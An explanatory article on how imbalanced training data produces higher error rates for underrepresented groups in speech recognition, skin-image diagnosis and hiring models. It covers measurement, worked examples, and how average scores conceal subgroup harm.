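# How imbalances in training data pass unnoticed into AI systems: accents, skin tone and hiring records

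## What imbalanced training data is and how its effects are measured

Training data is the examples from which a machine learning model learns its task. The data is imbalanced when the model can learn much more, or much more accurately, about some groups of people than about others, where a group is people who share a trait such as accent, skin tone or sex. One group may have far fewer examples, as when a collection of recorded speech holds thousands of hours of one accent and a few hours of another. The content of the examples can also be skewed, as when a company's hiring records favour men over equally able women. A model trained on imbalanced data can make more mistakes about one group, or treat its members less favourably, while the figures that its developers usually check look normal. Researchers have found this problem in speech recognition, in the diagnosis of skin disease from photographs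 and in software that ranks job applicants.

### How a model learns from labelled examples

Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model learns to reproduce. In automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, the input is a recording and the label is a transcript. For a skin model, the input is a photograph and the label is a diagnosis. For a hiring model, the input may be a CV and the label may be a past decision to hire or reject.

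During training, the model produces an answer for each example, and a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the label. The training procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over the examples. Developers keep some of the data out of training and use it afterwards to test the model. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this sequence step by step. Developers usually publish a single accuracy or error figure, averaged over everyone in the test set.

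This procedure does not track which speakers the errors affect. A misheard word counts the same in the average whoever spoke it, so a group with few recordings has little influence on the average that training lowers. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give non-native speakers as an example of a group that tends to have higher loss for this reason. They add that many services cannot check for this, because they never ask users which groups they belong to or do not know in advance which groups matter. The average can also improve greatly while some groups lag behind. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), which covers 26 accent groups, ordinary further training cut the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper-large model from 58.3% to 26.7%, but several accents still had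 high error rates.

### Three faults that go by the name of biased data

Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "biased data" because it covers too many different problems to help anyone fix them. They give the example of two hypothetical engineers. One is building a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves for women. Her colleague trains a model on human ratings of job candidates, and it rarely predicts that women are suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but the predictions don't change. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women. The colleague already had enough examples, but their labels recorded what raters thought of the candidates rather than how qualified they were, so every new example had the same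 bias.

The smile detector suffered from underrepresentation, which means that a group has too few examples for the model to learn its patterns well. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes underrepresentation from past injustice recorded in the data and from faulty measurement. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note that VoxPopuli, a multilingual collection with 1,800 hours of transcribed speech, has only 29 hours of English in 15 European accents, or 1.6% of the total. Underrepresentation can occur even when data is collected carefully. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfectly faithful sample, and the model may still be less reliable for it. A group's share alone does not show whether it has too few examples, because 5% of a very large collection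 may be enough.

Label bias means that the labels are systematically wrong or unfair for one group, however many examples of that group there are. If managers gave women lower job ratings than men for the same work, a model that predicts those ratings accurately will rate women lower too. The best-known case is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, observe that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on its training data or on test data from the same source, would reproduce the bias. The test would not reveal this, even if errors were counted separately for each group, because the test labels are biased in the same way as the training labels.

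How much harm the bad labels do depends partly on whether the model can tell the groups apart. Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a trait such as age, sex, race or skin tone. In each, they relabelled a random quarter of one group's diseased cases as healthy. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on correct labels. They also measured how well a classifier could identify the group from the image alone, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. When this score was below 0.9, the bad labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. All three pairings that used skin images fell in this range, including one that compared lighter with darker skin (0.891). For chest X-rays, which scored from 0.92 to 0.99, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy the easier it was to recognise.

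The experimenters' explanation is that a model that cannot tell the groups apart has to apply one rule to both, and the correct labels largely determine that rule because they are far more numerous. This is only slightly reassuring for skin images, because the experimenters chose the mislabelled cases at random, whereas a doctor's real mistakes may cluster in the cases that look least familiar. It is even less reassuring for hiring, because a CV often contains a proxy, a feature that reveals group membership indirectly, such as the name of a women's college. Deleting the applicant's sex from the record leaves the proxy in place, so a model can still learn a separate rule for women.

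The remaining fault is a mismatch of cases, in which the people a model is tested or used on differ in their conditions or circumstances from the people in its training data. Suppose a skin model learns mostly from common growths on light skin, and its test photographs of dark skin show mostly rare diseases. Its accuracy will be lower on dark skin, but some, perhaps all, of that drop comes from the diseases. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar hypothetical case for speech. If 1 in 20 of the men in a test set have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise, and only 1 in 100 of the women do, the software's worse results for men will seem to be due to their sex.

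This distinction affects how the problem can be repaired. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022), a discussion of medical imaging, separates differences in who the patients are and how common each disease is from differences in how doctors label the images. When only the patients or the disease rates differ, the link between what an image shows and what the patient has may still hold for every group. When the labelling differs, that link is wrong for some groups, and a model trained on it cannot be expected to work well across groups. In practice, these faults occur together. A transcriber who does not know a dialect may write down the wrong words, which adds label bias to speech data, and a firm that has hired few women has hiring records that are biased and contain few examples of women.

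### Counting errors

The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, give the formula as

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the software replaced with other words (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions) and N the number of words in a correct human transcript.

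Two errors from *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine speech models, show how the count works. A speaker with an Indian accent said the seven words "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and one version of Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". It replaced four words ("you" with "we", "grow" with "go", "sea" with "see" and "monkeys" with "happens"), left none out and added two ("and" and "what"). The WER is (4 + 0 + 2) / 7, or 86%. A different model put "the" before "carnations" in the sentence "in korea carnations express admiration love and gratitude". That is one insertion in eight words, a WER of 12.5%. If the model had also dropped "love", the WER would have been 2 / 8, or 25%.

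The measure is crude in that it counts a stray "the" the same as a word that changes the meaning. It can also exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of extra words.

Diagnosis and hiring need other measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases of a disease that a test or model detects.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears.
- Selection rate is the share of applicants whom an employer, or its software, selects.

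Sensitivity means little without specificity. A model that calls every mole a cancer detects all the cancers and clears nobody.

To compare groups, researchers compute the chosen measure for each group separately. This is less simple than it sounds. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging over each speaker's recordings first and then over speakers, since otherwise one talkative person can dominate a group's figure. They also work out how many speakers a comparison needs. If δ is the gap in WER and σ the typical spread between speakers (the standard deviation), the number in each group should be at least about

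n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points and a spread of 15, n is about 35. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many speakers, about 140. Recording more sentences from the same few people helps only up to a point, because people differ from one another. Herron and colleagues report that speech recognition works worse for women than for men in some studies and better in others. Small or lopsided samples may partly explain the disagreement.

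### The gap as a difference and as a ratio

The group gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, a gap of 16 percentage points. The rate for Black speakers was 1.84 times the rate for white speakers, or 84% higher. People often confuse percentages with percentage points. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) warns against this in guidance that draws on the World Health Organization's monitoring work.

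A difference and a ratio can rank two systems in opposite orders. Take two invented speech recognisers:

| System | WER, group 1 | WER, group 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 9% | 6 points | 3.0 |
| B | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 1.5 |

B is the more equal system by the ratio, but A is more equal by the difference. People in group 2 would be better off with A, which gets 9 in every 100 of their words wrong, compared with 45 for B.

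Ginjala and colleagues found nearly the same situation in real systems. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent model built on a large language model, had a WER of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. Wav2Vec2-large, an older design, had WERs of 26.3% and 41.6%. The older model has a much smaller ratio between the two groups (1.58 against about 3) but a much larger difference (15.3 percentage points against 5.7). Ginjala and colleagues call its apparent fairness "low-accuracy parity" because it performs badly for everyone.

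The absolute gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions over time. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, report that the gap between Black and white infant mortality in the United States narrowed from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1988, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07. Both rates fell, but the ratio rose because the white rate fell by a larger proportion. The same can happen in speech recognition, where even a small remaining gap becomes a large ratio as the error rate for the best-served speakers approaches zero.

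Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures, as *Race and Mortality Revisited* points out about health statistics. If a skin model detects 95% of cancers in one group and 90% in another, the sensitivities are nearly equal, with a ratio of about 0.95. But the model misses 5% of cancers in the first group and 10% in the second, which is twice the rate. The difference is 5 percentage points whether one counts detected or missed cancers.

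American employment regulation compares groups' selection rates as a ratio. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that selects 60% of men and 45% of women has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the threshold. Selecting 4% of men and 3% of women gives the same ratio, although the difference is only one percentage point. The rule may not last, because the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (October 2026).

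Published gaps are therefore hard to compare unless one knows how the researchers calculated them. Metzger and colleagues subtract the WER of a standard accent from that of the accent with the highest WER. *Towards Fair ASR* subtracts the lowest WER among its 26 groups from the highest, a difference that tends to grow with the number of groups. Ginjala and colleagues divide the highest WER by the lowest. Both they and Bergen and colleagues advise reporting absolute and relative figures together, and the table above supports that advice.

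### Two senses of "unnoticed"

An imbalance in the data can pass unnoticed in two ways. First, the average score does not show the gap between groups. If few of the people in the test set belong to a group, its errors hardly change the average, and a developer who looks only at that figure will conclude that the system works well. Second, the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer, may not show the gap either. A user might reasonably hope that confidence would drop when the model makes an error in transcribing speech or classifying a photograph. If it stays high, the individual answer gives no sign of the error, and confidence no longer matches the share of answers that are right (a failure of calibration).

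Both claims need testing, since either could fail in a particular case. A gap affecting a large enough group would noticeably lower the average. A model might well assign lower confidence to its transcripts of the speakers it gets wrong, and its confidence scores would then be a usable warning.

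## How a small share of the training data becomes a higher error rate

The average loss that training lowers is a weighted sum of the groups' losses. With two groups, A and B, and with s for B's share of the examples,

average loss = (1 − s) × loss of A + s × loss of B

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) write the same sum for any number of groups, multiplying each group's loss by its share of the data. If B makes up 5% of the data, lowering its error by 10 percentage points lowers the average by half a point, the same as lowering A's error by about 0.53 points. Training can therefore favor a change that lowers A's error slightly, even if it raises B's error much more.

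A small share of the training data can raise group B's error rate in two ways. The first is compromise, where a single rule has to serve both groups and training produces one that suits the larger group. The second is scarcity, where the model can learn a separate rule for B but has few examples to learn it from. Scarcity can occur without any conflict between the groups.

### Compromise

Suppose a lender's model predicts from a score x whether an applicant will repay a loan. Scores in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In group A, everyone who scores above 0.5 repays and nobody else does. In group B, the true cut-off is 0.3. The model must use the same cut-off, c, for everyone.

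If c lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the model wrongly approves members of A who score between c and 0.5, and wrongly refuses members of B who score between 0.3 and c. A's error rate is 0.5 − c and B's is c − 0.3, so

average error = (1 − s)(0.5 − c) + s(c − 0.3)

Raising c by 0.01 lowers A's error by one percentage point and raises B's by the same amount. The average falls as long as A is the larger group, so the best cut-off is 0.5 whenever s is below one half.

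| B's share | Best cut-off | A's error | B's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 49% | 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 51% | 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 9.8% |

Group B's error rate stays the same as its share of the data rises from 5% to 49%. Once its share passes 50%, all the errors fall on group A instead. A cut-off of 0.4 would give each group a 10% error rate, but when B makes up 5% of the data, this would raise the average error rate from its minimum of 1% to 10%.

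The sudden switch comes from counting every mistake as one whole error. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a model that must give the same number for two groups, whose true values are −1 and 1. If the loss is the distance from the true value, the best answer jumps to −1 as soon as the group at −1 is larger. If the loss is the squared distance, the best answer is the average of all the values. With the smaller group at 5%, that average is −0.9, which gives losses of 0.01 for the larger group and 3.61 for the smaller. With the smaller group at 49%, the losses are 0.96 and 1.04. Under a squared loss, each increase in a group's share lowers its loss a little.

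The lending example resembles a slide from a talk by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, described in the blog post *why might machine learning be unfair* (2016). On the slide, one population is more creditworthy but has lower scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and a single classifier for both populations judges the majority more accurately. Moritz Hardt's 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* describes a social network that tries to detect fake user names. A rare name is suspicious among white Americans, but genuine names are far more varied in some ethnic groups. Hardt points out that an overall error rate of 5% could mean a 50% error rate on ethnic names and no errors on the rest. These figures imply that one name in ten is ethnic.

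Separate rules would remove the conflict, but Hardt lists several obstacles. The developer would have to record group membership and act on it, which people may object to. Groups also overlap and have no sharp boundaries. Finally, learning a combination of two simple rules can take much more computation than learning either one.

Large neural networks are flexible enough to learn such combinations, but may learn them slowly. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part, as above. They prove that, under strong imbalance and some technical conditions, each solution for the full data lies very close to one that ignores the minority. In an image experiment with a minority of about 3%, the weights (internal numbers) of the two solutions differed by only 0.6%. Training still took an average of 469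 passes through the data to move from the majority-only solution to the full one, because the loss changes very little between them.

The same team trained seven networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after cutting one class from 5,000 images to 50. Depending on the network, reaching 90% accuracy on the rare class took 145% to 450% longer than reaching 90% overall. The largest networks had the shortest delays. On census records, where the minority was high-income women (3% of the data), the delay was 416%. A developer who stops training once the overall accuracy looks good would stop too early for these minorities. The team measured accuracy on the training examples themselves, so the results show when a network fits the rare cases but not how well it handles new ones.

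### Scarcity

If the lender's model uses a separate cut-off for each group, the compromise disappears, but the model has to estimate B's cut-off from B's examples. Errors in statistical estimates often shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. If B makes up 5% of 10,000 examples, there are 500 from B and 9,500 from A, or 19 times as many. The square root of 19 is about 4.4, so the estimation error for B is about 4.4 times as large. For an estimated repayment rate near 50%, for example, the typical error would be about 0.5 percentage points for A and 2.2 for B.

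Collecting more data with the same mix reduces the error from scarcity but not the error from compromise, which depends on each group's share of the data. If the lender collected a hundred times as much data, B would have 50,000 examples, and the typical error in its estimated repayment rate would fall from 2.2 points to 0.22, but B's 20% error under a shared cut-off would not change.

Rolf and colleagues consider two groups with the same relationship between inputs and outcome, except that one group's outcomes are higher by a constant amount. The model can learn the shared relationship from everyone's data, but it can learn a group's constant only from that group's members. Estimating the constant adds a squared error proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples from the group. If a group has one-nineteenth as many examples, this added squared error is 19 times as large, and the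 estimate of the constant is typically off by 4.4 times as much. An accent may work similarly, since it shares its vocabulary and most of its grammar with other accents but has some vowels of its own.

The square root is a common rate, but not the only one. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) considers the favourable case in which some rule fits each group without error. The guaranteed limit on a group's error rate is then inversely proportional to the expected number of its examples, so a group with one-nineteenth as many examples has a limit about 19 times as high.

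Training a separate model for each group avoids a compromise between them but gives each model less data. In preliminary tests reported in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found that this raised both groups' error rates, because neither model could learn from the other group's data. However, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) shows that, for a simple kind of regression model, one model trained on everyone can have a wider gap between groups than separate models would, even when the groups are the same size.

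### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues offer a way to work out which problem a model has. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a model on each. The typical prediction for a person is the one that most of these models make. A group's error then has three parts:

- Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available information.
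- Bias is the extra error from the typical prediction differing from the best possible one.
- Variance is the extra error from individual models differing from the typical prediction.

"Bias" is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with label bias. The group gap is the sum of the differences in each part:

gap = | (noise of A − noise of B) + (bias of A − bias of B) + (variance of A − variance of B) |

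In the lending example there is no noise, because the score determines who repays. Having too few examples adds variance, but with a large training set there is hardly any, so B's 20% error is all bias.

More data of the same kind reduces variance. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model, and reducing noise requires new information about the people concerned. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can give them equal expected error only if it gets such information or makes worse predictions than it could. Changing the mix of the data can move bias from one group to another, as happens in the lending example when group B makes up more than half of the data.

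The split takes the labels as correct, so it cannot reveal label bias, which Chen and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

### Learning curves by group

A learning curve shows how error changes as training data grows. Chen and colleagues fit one to each group, using the formula

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples, α and β set the height and steepness of the curve, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The first term is mostly variance, and δ contains the noise and any lasting bias. If two groups have different values of δ, more data of the same kind will not close the gap.

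Chen and colleagues tested this on American census records, using a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut this gap by 40%, but they estimated from fitted curves that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. The model also wrongly classed 11.1% of low-earning men and 3.3% of low-earning women as high earners, a gap that they estimated would stay at about 8 points. Women were the smaller group in these records, yet the model made fewer errors about them overall, apparently because men's incomes were noisier. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables explain less about women's salaries in these jobs.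 If so, more detailed job categories might help more than additional records.

Group size was also a poor guide to error in their test on 25,879 intensive care patients, where the model predicted deaths from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients. In the test on book reviews, however, predicted ratings were less accurate for the smaller group, books by women, and the curves suggested that collecting more reviews of those books could eliminate the gap.

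Rolf and colleagues add a term for what a group gains from everyone's data:

error of group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The constants σ and τ measure how much each count matters, and the exponents p and q measure how quickly the error falls as each count grows. The researchers fitted the formula to five data sets by training models on samples with many group mixes and sizes. For one group in each data set, the table gives p and the change implied by p in the own-group part of the error if that group had one-nineteenth as many examples.

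| Task | Group | Exponent p | Own-group part grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: air or land | Animals | 0.47 | 4.0 |
| Skin lesions: malignant or benign | Patients aged 55 and over | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Online courses: certificate earned | Secondary education or less | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Book reviews: rating | History books | 0.074 | 1.2 |
| Census records: high income | Women | 0.018 | 1.05 |

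Only the photograph task has an exponent close to 0.5, the value in the square-root rule. In that task, the number of examples from a group explained most of the group's error, and the total number of examples hardly mattered. The total had more influence for book reviews, courses and incomes. This contrast between tasks is more informative than any single row. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact values, since quite different exponents can fit the same results.

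In experiments that kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only the mix of groups, each group's error could change considerably while the overall error stayed almost flat across the middle of the range. The overall error rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin images.

A developer who cares only about the average error may still want extra examples from a small group, because the first few hundred examples from a scarce group reduce error more than the same number added to a group that already has thousands. If the groups are equally hard to learn and p is 0.5, the formula implies that a group making up 5% of the population should supply about 12% of the training data. This applies only to errors caused by scarcity, so raising B's share to 12% in the lending example would not help.

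### When a group's share matters little

If the same pattern holds in two groups, a model can learn it from either group's examples, and the mix doesn't matter. In the formula above, σ is then zero. It is harder to tell in advance whether two groups share a pattern. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on data sets of constant size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this for many groupings of chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Some groups gained nothing from a larger share. The X-ray model was as accurate for older patients when its further training included none of them as when it included only them. But the skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none of them.

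How differently the model represented the groups internally, among examples with the same label, helped predict which groups would benefit. Scarcity in the original data and poor initial accuracy were not reliable predictors. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits, some red and some green, into odd and even. Changing the proportions of the colours made almost no difference, because a red 7 and a green 7 have the same shape, but changing the proportion of low and high digits made a large one, because seeing many examples of 1 and 3 does little to teach a model what a 7 looks like.

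They also prove a limit for models whose internal representation stays fixed. Let ε be the largest difference in the probability of any feature or combination of features in that representation between members of the two groups who have the same label. Changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, neither group's accuracy can change by more than 2 percentage points. In the lending example, ε is much larger, because people who score between 0.3 and 0.5 repay if they belong to B and default if they belong to A.

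In two large models for reading X-rays, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle or type of X-ray raised accuracy by about 3 points. Alloula and colleagues caution that a finding for white and non-white patients may not hold for finer ethnic groups. They also warn that people could misuse such findings to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups. In most of their tests, they retrained only the last layer of the model, which limits how much the mix of training data can affect the results. The effects were up to ten times as steep when they retrained the whole model or started from scratch.

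Adding data from elsewhere has less predictable effects than changing the mix. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one American hospital, then added 1,000 more from either the same hospital or a different one. On average across 12 hospitals, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Raising a group's share did not reliably help that group, and even adding patients from the same hospital sometimes made its results worse. Some of this variation may be due to chance. One hospital had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven.

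Tan and colleagues found that how often the outcome occurs is a better guide. If 10% of a group's patients have an outcome and the model predicts it for 20% of them, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Adding data tended to improve accuracy when it brought the predicted rate closer to the true rate. Rolf and colleagues had seen something similar in skin images. Of their 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from one study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out improved the model's ranking of malignant above benign lesions in the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

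### When badly served users leave

So far the mix of the data has been fixed. Many services retrain their models on data from their own users, and users who get poor results may leave. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the loop with a simple equation for each group:

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + new users

Suppose that in each round, every group gains 1,000 new users and loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, where departures equal arrivals, and a group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000. The second group supplies only a third of the next training set, even though both groups gain the same number of new users. If its error rate then rises to 25%, it shrinks to 4,000 users. This spiral continues only if a group's error rate rises enough as its share of the training data falls, so groups whose data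 follow the same pattern are largely safe from it.

The spiral can begin even when a model treats groups equally at first. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size for which one rule worked equally well. Small random differences made one group slightly smaller, the retrained model then worked better for the larger group, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the smaller group remained. They prove that an equal starting point is unstable when improving the results for one group worsens them enough for another.

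The researchers also had workers on a crowdsourcing site type tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixes of standard American English and African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken by many African Americans. The workers then said whether they would keep using the system. Running the full loop online would have cost too much, so the researchers put 1,000 people's responses into the equation and calculated the later rounds. The departures are therefore based on what people said they would do after copying tweets assigned to them.

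More recent work develops the idea but does not observe it in a real service. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls it a "sampling feedback loop" and extends it to admissions, where a group with low acceptance rates may stop applying. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates a platform with 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups. Users who receive no recommendation leave, and the chance of receiving one is 40% in one group and 50% in the other. New users tend to resemble those already there. The population becomes stable but skewed, so the loop can leave a group permanently smaller without driving it out. The model may not apply to people who cannot easily leave, such as hospital patients.

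The loop can even lower the overall error rate. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that a shrinking group counts for less in the average. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users and has a 30% error rate, while everyone else has a 5% error rate. The average error rate is 10%. If the group shrinks to 5% of users and its error rate rises to 40%, the average falls to 6.75%.

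## How average scores hide the errors of small groups

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data, so it contains each group in about the same proportion as the training set. If group B makes up 5% of the data, a test set of 1,000 people will include about 50 from B. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method gives more weight to groups that appear more often in the data.

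Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of cases in both the majority group and a smaller group, B. A new version lowers the majority's error rate to 9% but doubles B's to 20%.

old average = 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 10% = 10%

new average = 0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 20% = 9.55%

A developer who compares only the averages will choose the new version. B counts for so little in the average that its error rate could rise to almost 29% and the average would still improve. An average that gives each group's rate equal weight would reveal the problem, because it rises from 10% to 14.5%, but the developer would have to know who belongs to B to calculate it.

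### A speech model that improved on average

Pruning removes parts of a trained model so that it needs less computation. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, studied how it affects different groups of speakers. Their speech recogniser used an encoder from Whisper to process the sound, a language model to write the text, and a small projector to connect them. They used encoders with 12, 24 and 32 layers and removed the top layers two at a time. After each cut, they retrained the projector on 100 hours of English from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. They used no information about groups in training and judged the models by average word error rate, as developers commonly do. They tested each version on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,417 recordings whose speakers had reported their ethnicity, age, gender and social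 background.

The results for the largest encoder were:

| Layers removed | Average WER | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 points | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

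The error rate for Black speakers, already the highest of any ethnic group, rose by 0.9 points after the first cut, even though the cut seemed to make the model cheaper and slightly better.

Black speakers supplied 30% of the recordings in this test, more than any other ethnic group. Weighted by the number of recordings, their higher error rate added about 0.27 points to the average. An improvement of 2.5 points for Native American speakers, who supplied 17% of the recordings, subtracted about 0.44, and small improvements in other groups subtracted the rest. An average can therefore hide harm even to a large group if other groups improve enough. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found similar cancellation in language models, where a stable overall stereotyping score could hide opposite changes in different demographic groups.

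After the first cut, the average word error rate rose too, but it still understated the damage. Kolluri and colleagues treated a model as usable if its average error rate was 40% or less. With six layers removed, the model's average was within that limit, but its error rate for Black speakers was above it. The gap between men and women grew from 3.3 to 11.1 points, with men worse off. The gap between age groups narrowed because the error rate rose least for the oldest speakers, who had started with the highest rate.

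The average hid the harm only in the largest model. In the two smaller models, the first cut raised the average by 2.3 and 10.8 points, which any developer would notice.

The researchers also tried low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights inside the language model without changing the original ones. It lowered the unpruned model's average WER from 21.6% to 17.7% and helped every ethnic group except Native Hawaiian speakers, whose rate rose from 13.4% to 13.8%. The ratio of Black to Asian speakers' error rates rose from 1.99 to 2.20, but the difference hardly changed because both groups improved by nearly the same number of points. With eight layers removed, the adaptation lowered Asian speakers' error rate by 4.3 points and Black speakers' by only 1.7, so the difference widened as well. In the adapted model, the first removal of layers raised the average WER from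 17.7% to 18.9%, so the loss of accuracy was visible in the average.

Another pruning method had a larger effect. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) removed half of the individual weights from Whisper's largest version without retraining it. On Fair-Speech, the WER rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 for Asian speakers, and did not rise for white speakers. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the gap in correction time between Black and Asian speakers grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. In Whisper's smallest version, however, the same pruning reduced the ratio between the groups' error rates, because the best-served group's rate rose proportionally more.

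Not all compression has this effect. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, reduced the ratio between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons, although average WER rose in all of them. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers changed little for most groups, but it raised WER by up to 3.35 points for four African accents, each with about 100 recordings or fewer. A fairness test of the full model may therefore reveal little about the compressed version that people use.

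The small rise in the first study is less certain than the large later ones. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, with a single random seed, and another run might have changed the result for the first cut. They also tested statistical significance by resampling recordings as if each were independent, even though the Fair-Speech recordings come from only 593 speakers. Their results for accents were mixed. On Common Voice, the average error rate rose from the first cut (12.1% to 13.0%), so the decline in performance was visible in the average. The gap between error rates for Indian or South Asian accents and American ones grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points over eight layers, but the ratio stayed at about 1.4. In Dutch, the ratio of error rates between speakers from Belgium and the Netherlands also changed little.

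### Records without group labels

Both pruning studies depended on speakers who had stated their ethnicity. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) states that most institutions that audit their models lack complete information of this kind. Some never collected it, some have inconsistent records, and some asked people who declined to answer. Laws can also prevent collection. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data so that they could not use it to discriminate on purpose. Without that data, unintentional discrimination is also harder to detect.

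When people can choose whether to give details such as their accent, those who give them may differ from those who do not. Common Voice makes stating an accent optional, and the accent comparison in the pruning study covered only 3,008 of the 16,391 English test recordings. Many collections of skin images have no record of skin tone.

Feeney and colleagues examined six public collections of heart ultrasound scans. As originally released, only one included complete data on race and ethnicity, and two included no data on patients' age, sex or race. The recorded categories can also be wrong or vague. When the researchers checked the hospital records for one collection, they found that the patients listed as "Other" were mostly Asian or had no stated ethnicity.

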